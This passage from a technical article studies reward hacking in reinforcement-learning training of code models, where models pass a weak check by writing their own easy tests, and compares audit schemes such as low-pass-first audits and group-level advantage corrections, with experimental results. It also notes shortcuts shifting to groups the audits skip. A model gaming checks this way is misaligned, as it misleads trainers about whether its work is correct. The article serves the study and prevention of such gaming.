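which is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. In the puzzle this is −0.8, and with a binary reward it is −1. If all the passes in a group are accepted failures and all the other rollouts have reward $b$, the penalty reverses every advantage exactly. The accepted failures go from +0.935 to −0.935, and the rollouts that failed the cheap check go from −0.935 to +0.935. The trainer thus reinforces patches that fail the cheap check, because they are the best available alternative in that group.

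A heavier penalty adds almost nothing in such a group when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because any $c$ below $b$ then gives nearly the same advantages. In a single training run with $b = 0.5$, a penalty of −0.25 also eliminated nearly all accepted failures. The reflected penalty would have been −2.5, and under the deterrence inequality we would expect the two to have very different effects.

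### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

An accepted failure gains most when few of the other rollouts pass. With division by the standard deviation, each of $k$ passing rollouts has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}} .$$

The table gives this for groups of eight. The last column shows how much each audit lowers the hack mass if all the passes are accepted failures and the trainer uses the reflected penalty.

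| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Fall in hack mass per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight, an audit has seven times as much effect when there is one pass as when there are seven, and there is nothing to reverse when all eight pass.

This leads to low-pass-first audits:

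1. Run the cheap check on the whole batch, and set the budget at a fraction $p$ of the rollouts that pass.
2. Sort the groups by their number of passes, fewest first, leaving out groups with none and breaking ties at random.
3. Audit every pass in each group in turn until the next group would exceed the budget.
4. Audit that group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes, then stop.
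5. Give each caught failure the reward $2b - a$.

For example, suppose four groups have 1, 2, 5 and 8 passes and $p$ is 25%, so the budget is four audits. The trainer audits the first two groups, which uses three audits. It then audits the third group with probability 1/5, which uses one more audit on average.

Li and colleagues prove that this rule gives the lowest expected hack mass among rules that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and use one fixed penalty. The result holds for a fixed model state, and the number of accepted failures in a group may depend only on its number of passes and chance. The main condition is that $d_k$, the average fall in hack mass per audit in a group with $k$ passes, never rises as $k$ grows. The trainer then gets the most from its budget by running the most valuable audits first.

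The main condition can fail if accepted failures are concentrated in groups with many passes. By the table, if every pass in the four-pass groups is an accepted failure, auditing one-pass groups first is still better only if more than 38% of the passes in one-pass groups are accepted failures. On hard tasks, a lone pass could easily be a rare genuine solution.

To test whether the rule works with real groups, they took model checkpoints from both of their training environments and calculated the best choice in 144 cases. Low-pass-first was the best choice in 123 of them and very close to the best in the others.

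### Results on LeetCode problems

The larger set of selection experiments used LeetCode problems in an environment built by Wong, Engels and Nanda. A program passes the weak check if it passes either the problem's tests or a test function the model supplies, so the model can pass by writing an easy test function. The strong check always uses the problem's tests. The reward is 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing, and the reflected penalty is −2.5.

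Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by adjusting a small set of added weights. Each step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. Training ran for 40 steps from a checkpoint where 24.2% of rollouts were already accepted failures. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that were accepted failures in the last ten steps. Ranges cover three runs, and single figures come from one run unless noted.

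| Rollouts audited | Reward if caught | Accepted failures | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| 33% of passes, low-pass groups first | −2.5 | 0.00–0.16% | 1,314–1,385 |
| 33% of passes, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| 33% of passes, each chosen separately at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | About 2,650 |
| 8 low-pass groups per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
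| 8 low-pass groups per step | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | All passes |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0.00% in three runs | All passes |

Low-pass-first audits nearly eliminated accepted failures within about ten steps. With random audits under the same penalty and budget rule, accepted failures stayed almost as common as with no audits. The deterrence inequality predicts that random audits will fail, because at an audit rate of 33% an accepted failure still earns about 1.5 on average, well above the 0.5 for an ordinary failure. Low-pass-first audits worked at the same rate because the trainer used them where the advantages were largest. They also caught more accepted failures. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of them found one, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of randomly ordered groups.

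The low-pass-first runs also used about half as many audits as the random ones, because the audit budget is a share of passing rollouts and shrinks when accepted failures disappear.

The correction mattered as much as the choice of groups to audit. With the failure reward, auditing low-pass groups was no better than auditing random ones. Even auditing every pass left up to 21.1% accepted failures. One cause may be that a correct program can also include its own test function. The strong check accepts such a program, so training keeps reinforcing the habit, which produces an accepted failure on a harder problem.

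On 119 problems held out of training, models trained with randomly ordered group audits produced accepted failures in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% after low-pass-first audits. The share of correct answers did not differ detectably between the two. In the last ten training steps of the random-order runs, 84% to 95% of responses included their own test function, but many of these also solved the problem. Someone tracking only the share of correct answers during training would have missed how common this behavior had become.

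### How small the budget can be

Low-pass-first audits failed with a budget of 10% of passes. In two runs, accepted failures ended at 40.2% and 45.0%, because the audits covered too few groups to outweigh the reinforcement in the rest. With a 20% budget, accepted failures ended at 0.12% and 0.27%.

Even a 20% budget wasn't enough when audits began later in training. In a single run that started 40 steps later in the unaudited training, low-pass-first audits with this budget ended with 31.25% accepted failures. The budget needed therefore seems to depend on how well established the behavior already is, which favors auditing early.

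Raising the penalty didn't make up for too few audits. With a 10% budget and a penalty of −11.5, accepted failures fell to 2.0% about halfway through the 40 steps, rose to 10.2% in the last five, and reached 44.9% within ten more steps. Enlarging the corrections after computing the advantages worked better. When Li and colleagues multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1, accepted failures were only 0.04% with the same 10% budget, which used a third as many audits as the 33% budget. Each result comes from a single run.

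Before training began, they could often predict whether a plan would work. They computed the plan's hack mass on about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, and predicted that accepted failures would nearly disappear if the hack mass was negative and persist if it was positive. The prediction was correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

The size of the hack mass was less useful. A rule that audited parts of groups reduced it more than low-pass-first did, but led to worse training results. In the comparison from the later checkpoint, that rule ended with 47.81% accepted failures, against 31.25% for low-pass-first. Computing the hack mass also requires running the strong check on every pass among those prompts. One such set for the puzzle had 5,250 passes, which would take 1,750 machine-hours to check with the example's 20-minute suite.

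### Correcting a whole group's advantages

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman propose a different use of the budget in their October 23, 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues, the three worked with stored rollouts from software-engineering tasks and trained no model. They asked how accurately a limited number of audits can reproduce the training signal from running the full suite on every rollout.

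Their method corrects advantages instead of rewards. The trainer audits a group with probability $q$. Let $Z$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, $A_i^{\text{cheap}}$ the advantage from the cheap check, and $A_i^{\text{full}}$ the advantage after auditing every pass in the group. Rollout $i$ then has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = A_i^{\text{cheap}} + \frac{Z}{q}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{cheap}}\right) .$$

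Since $Z/q$ averages 1, the average of $\hat{A}_i$ is $A_i^{\text{full}}$. This holds even when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because it does so before applying the weight.

Auditing only some groups makes the updates noisier. In the group with four accepted failures, with the reflected penalty and $q = 0.28$, each accepted failure has an advantage of +0.94 when the trainer skips the group and −5.75 when it audits it. On average, the advantage is −0.94, as in a full audit, but neither value is close to that.

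Li and colleagues tested the method during training with the reflected penalty. On LeetCode problems with a 33% budget, accepted failures ended at 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16% in three runs, and accuracy on new problems didn't detectably differ from that of low-pass-first. With a 10% budget, where unscaled low-pass-first audits had failed, accepted failures ended at 0.82% in one run with the group-level correction.

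The accuracy results were clearer on the puzzle. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B for 40 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, starting from a checkpoint with 25.4% accepted failures. The budget was 28% of passes, except when they audited everything. They measured accuracy on 1,000 new puzzles.

| Method | Runs | Accepted failures, last ten steps | Accuracy compared with low-pass-first | Audits used |
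|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass-first | 3 | Below 1% | – | 1,393–1,403 |
| Every pass audited | 3 | Below 2% | From 2.1 points higher to 2.2 lower | 4,931–5,089 |
| Inverse-probability weighting, centered advantages | 3 | Below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,225–1,355 |
| Group-level correction, equal audit rates | 3 | 0.35–2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 in one run |
| Group-level correction, higher rates for low-pass groups | 1 | 0.27% | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |
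| Whole groups in random order | 1 | 50.12% | 5.3 points lower | 2,368 |

Both unbiased methods nearly eliminated accepted failures but lost accuracy. Auditing every pass lost little or no accuracy. Both methods match the update from auditing every pass on average, so the likely cause of their loss is the randomness of individual updates, not the update they target. More frequent audits of low-pass groups recovered most of the lost accuracy for the group-level correction, though only in one run.

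Two other explanations for the accuracy gap fit the results less well. Inverse-probability weighting left 3.3% to 13.9% of answers unfinished at the length limit, but letting the model finish them made only 9 of 1,779 correct. The low-pass-first runs divided advantages by the standard deviation, while the weighted runs didn't. But when Li and colleagues removed this division from low-pass-first, its accuracy rose by about two points in the two runs they tested.

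The audit correction from Moya and colleagues worked on a small copying task but did badly on the puzzle. The original version made the model collapse within one step, and an adapted version ended with 64.80% accepted failures. Removing the projection, which is meant to protect the acceptance rate, reduced this to 15.20%. These are single runs of an altered method, but they show that results can depend heavily on the model and optimizer.

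### Why one method favors few passes and the other many

Sakib and colleagues audit groups with more passes more often, the opposite of low-pass-first. They want an accurate estimate of the full-suite signal, so they use audits where these reduce the variance most. For one rollout, the variance of the corrected advantage is

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{cheap}}\right)^2 ,$$

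which is large when the full suite would change the advantage a lot and the trainer seldom audits the group.

A full rerun could change more verdicts in groups with more passes. If 7.8% of passes are accepted failures, as in the full reruns of accepted SWE-bench patches, and they occur independently, a group with one pass has a 7.8% chance of containing an accepted failure, and a group with eight passes has a 48% chance. When all eight rollouts in a group pass the partial check, each gets an advantage of zero, so without an audit, training treats a broken patch the same as the others. Low-pass-first audits such a group last.

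Auditing groups with many passes more often isn't always the best way to reduce variance. When Li and colleagues chose audit rates to reduce the variance of the group-level correction on the puzzle, the best rates were lower for groups with more passes. Auditing those groups uses more of the rerun budget, and whether that is worthwhile depends on where the accepted failures are.

The two methods suit different problems. Low-pass-first is designed to stop a shortcut that is taking over, but it biases the update. When an agent is mostly honest and only occasionally breaks a test, an accurate signal is more useful, if the trainer can keep the noise down.

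### From puzzles to repositories

Neither training environment resembles a partial rerun of a repository's tests. In both, the model could alter what the weaker check examined, and one kind of shortcut accounted for most or all of the failures it accepted. Penalizing that shortcut on a few tasks could therefore discourage it everywhere. Regressions are more varied, so punishing a patch that breaks a date parser may do nothing to prevent one that breaks a login page. In that case, a small budget of full reruns could help much less.

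The models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the runs were too short to show whether the shortcuts would return later. Li and colleagues also note that it was practical to run their strong check on everything, and that they treated it as reliable. If the strong check misses some shortcuts, training would push the model toward them.

Even a full rerun can pass a wrong fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 19.4% of 873 rollouts from one set of coding-agent training data passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the issue described. In another set, 2.3% of a sample of rewarded rollouts produced wrong fixes. Extra tests can help, but 61.9% of those that a language model wrote for this purpose failed on the reference fix.

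False alarms would do more harm under low-pass-first than under random audits. Suppose only one rollout of eight solves a hard task. Its advantage is +2.47, and the trainer audits its group early. If a flaky test fails during the audit, the reflected penalty changes the advantage to −2.47, and training discourages the only correct patch. Repeating failed tests before imposing a penalty is therefore even more important under low-pass-first.

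Accepted failures may also be so rare that finding them takes too much machine time. If they make up 7.8% of passes, random audits find one per 13 full reruns on average, and 13 reruns take more than four machine-hours in the example. At the start of the LeetCode runs, almost half of the random audits found one. An agent that solves most of its tasks also has many passes, so a budget set as a share of passes stays high even if the agent never takes a shortcut.

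Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first is also awkward to schedule. The trainer needs pass counts for the whole batch before it can sort the groups, so a 20-minute audit can't begin until the slowest group has finished its quick check. Systems that train on each group as it finishes would have to wait for the whole batch or use a fixed cutoff, such as auditing every group with at most three passes.

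*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits that take less compute than full reruns, used in a larger training system with 147 environments. Every one to three days, its developers searched the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files. They also looked for large clusters of identical scores, which usually meant that the model was giving a constant answer, and reconstructed what the model did in the three best sessions in each environment. Such audits can expose a shortcut that many rollouts share, but they would usually miss a patch that breaks one omitted test.

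Any rule for targeting audits can also miss failures that shift to groups the rule doesn't target. When Li and colleagues used the failure reward on LeetCode problems, the share of accepted failures in groups with at least 12 of 16 passes rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more accepted failures than random groups did.

A trainer can watch for this by reserving part of the budget for random audits. In the example with 400 passes and 112 audits per step, it could use 80 audits on low-pass groups and 32 on a random tenth of the other 320 passes. If 7.8% of those 320 were accepted failures, the random audits would find about 25 of them over ten steps, enough to estimate their total number to within about 20%.
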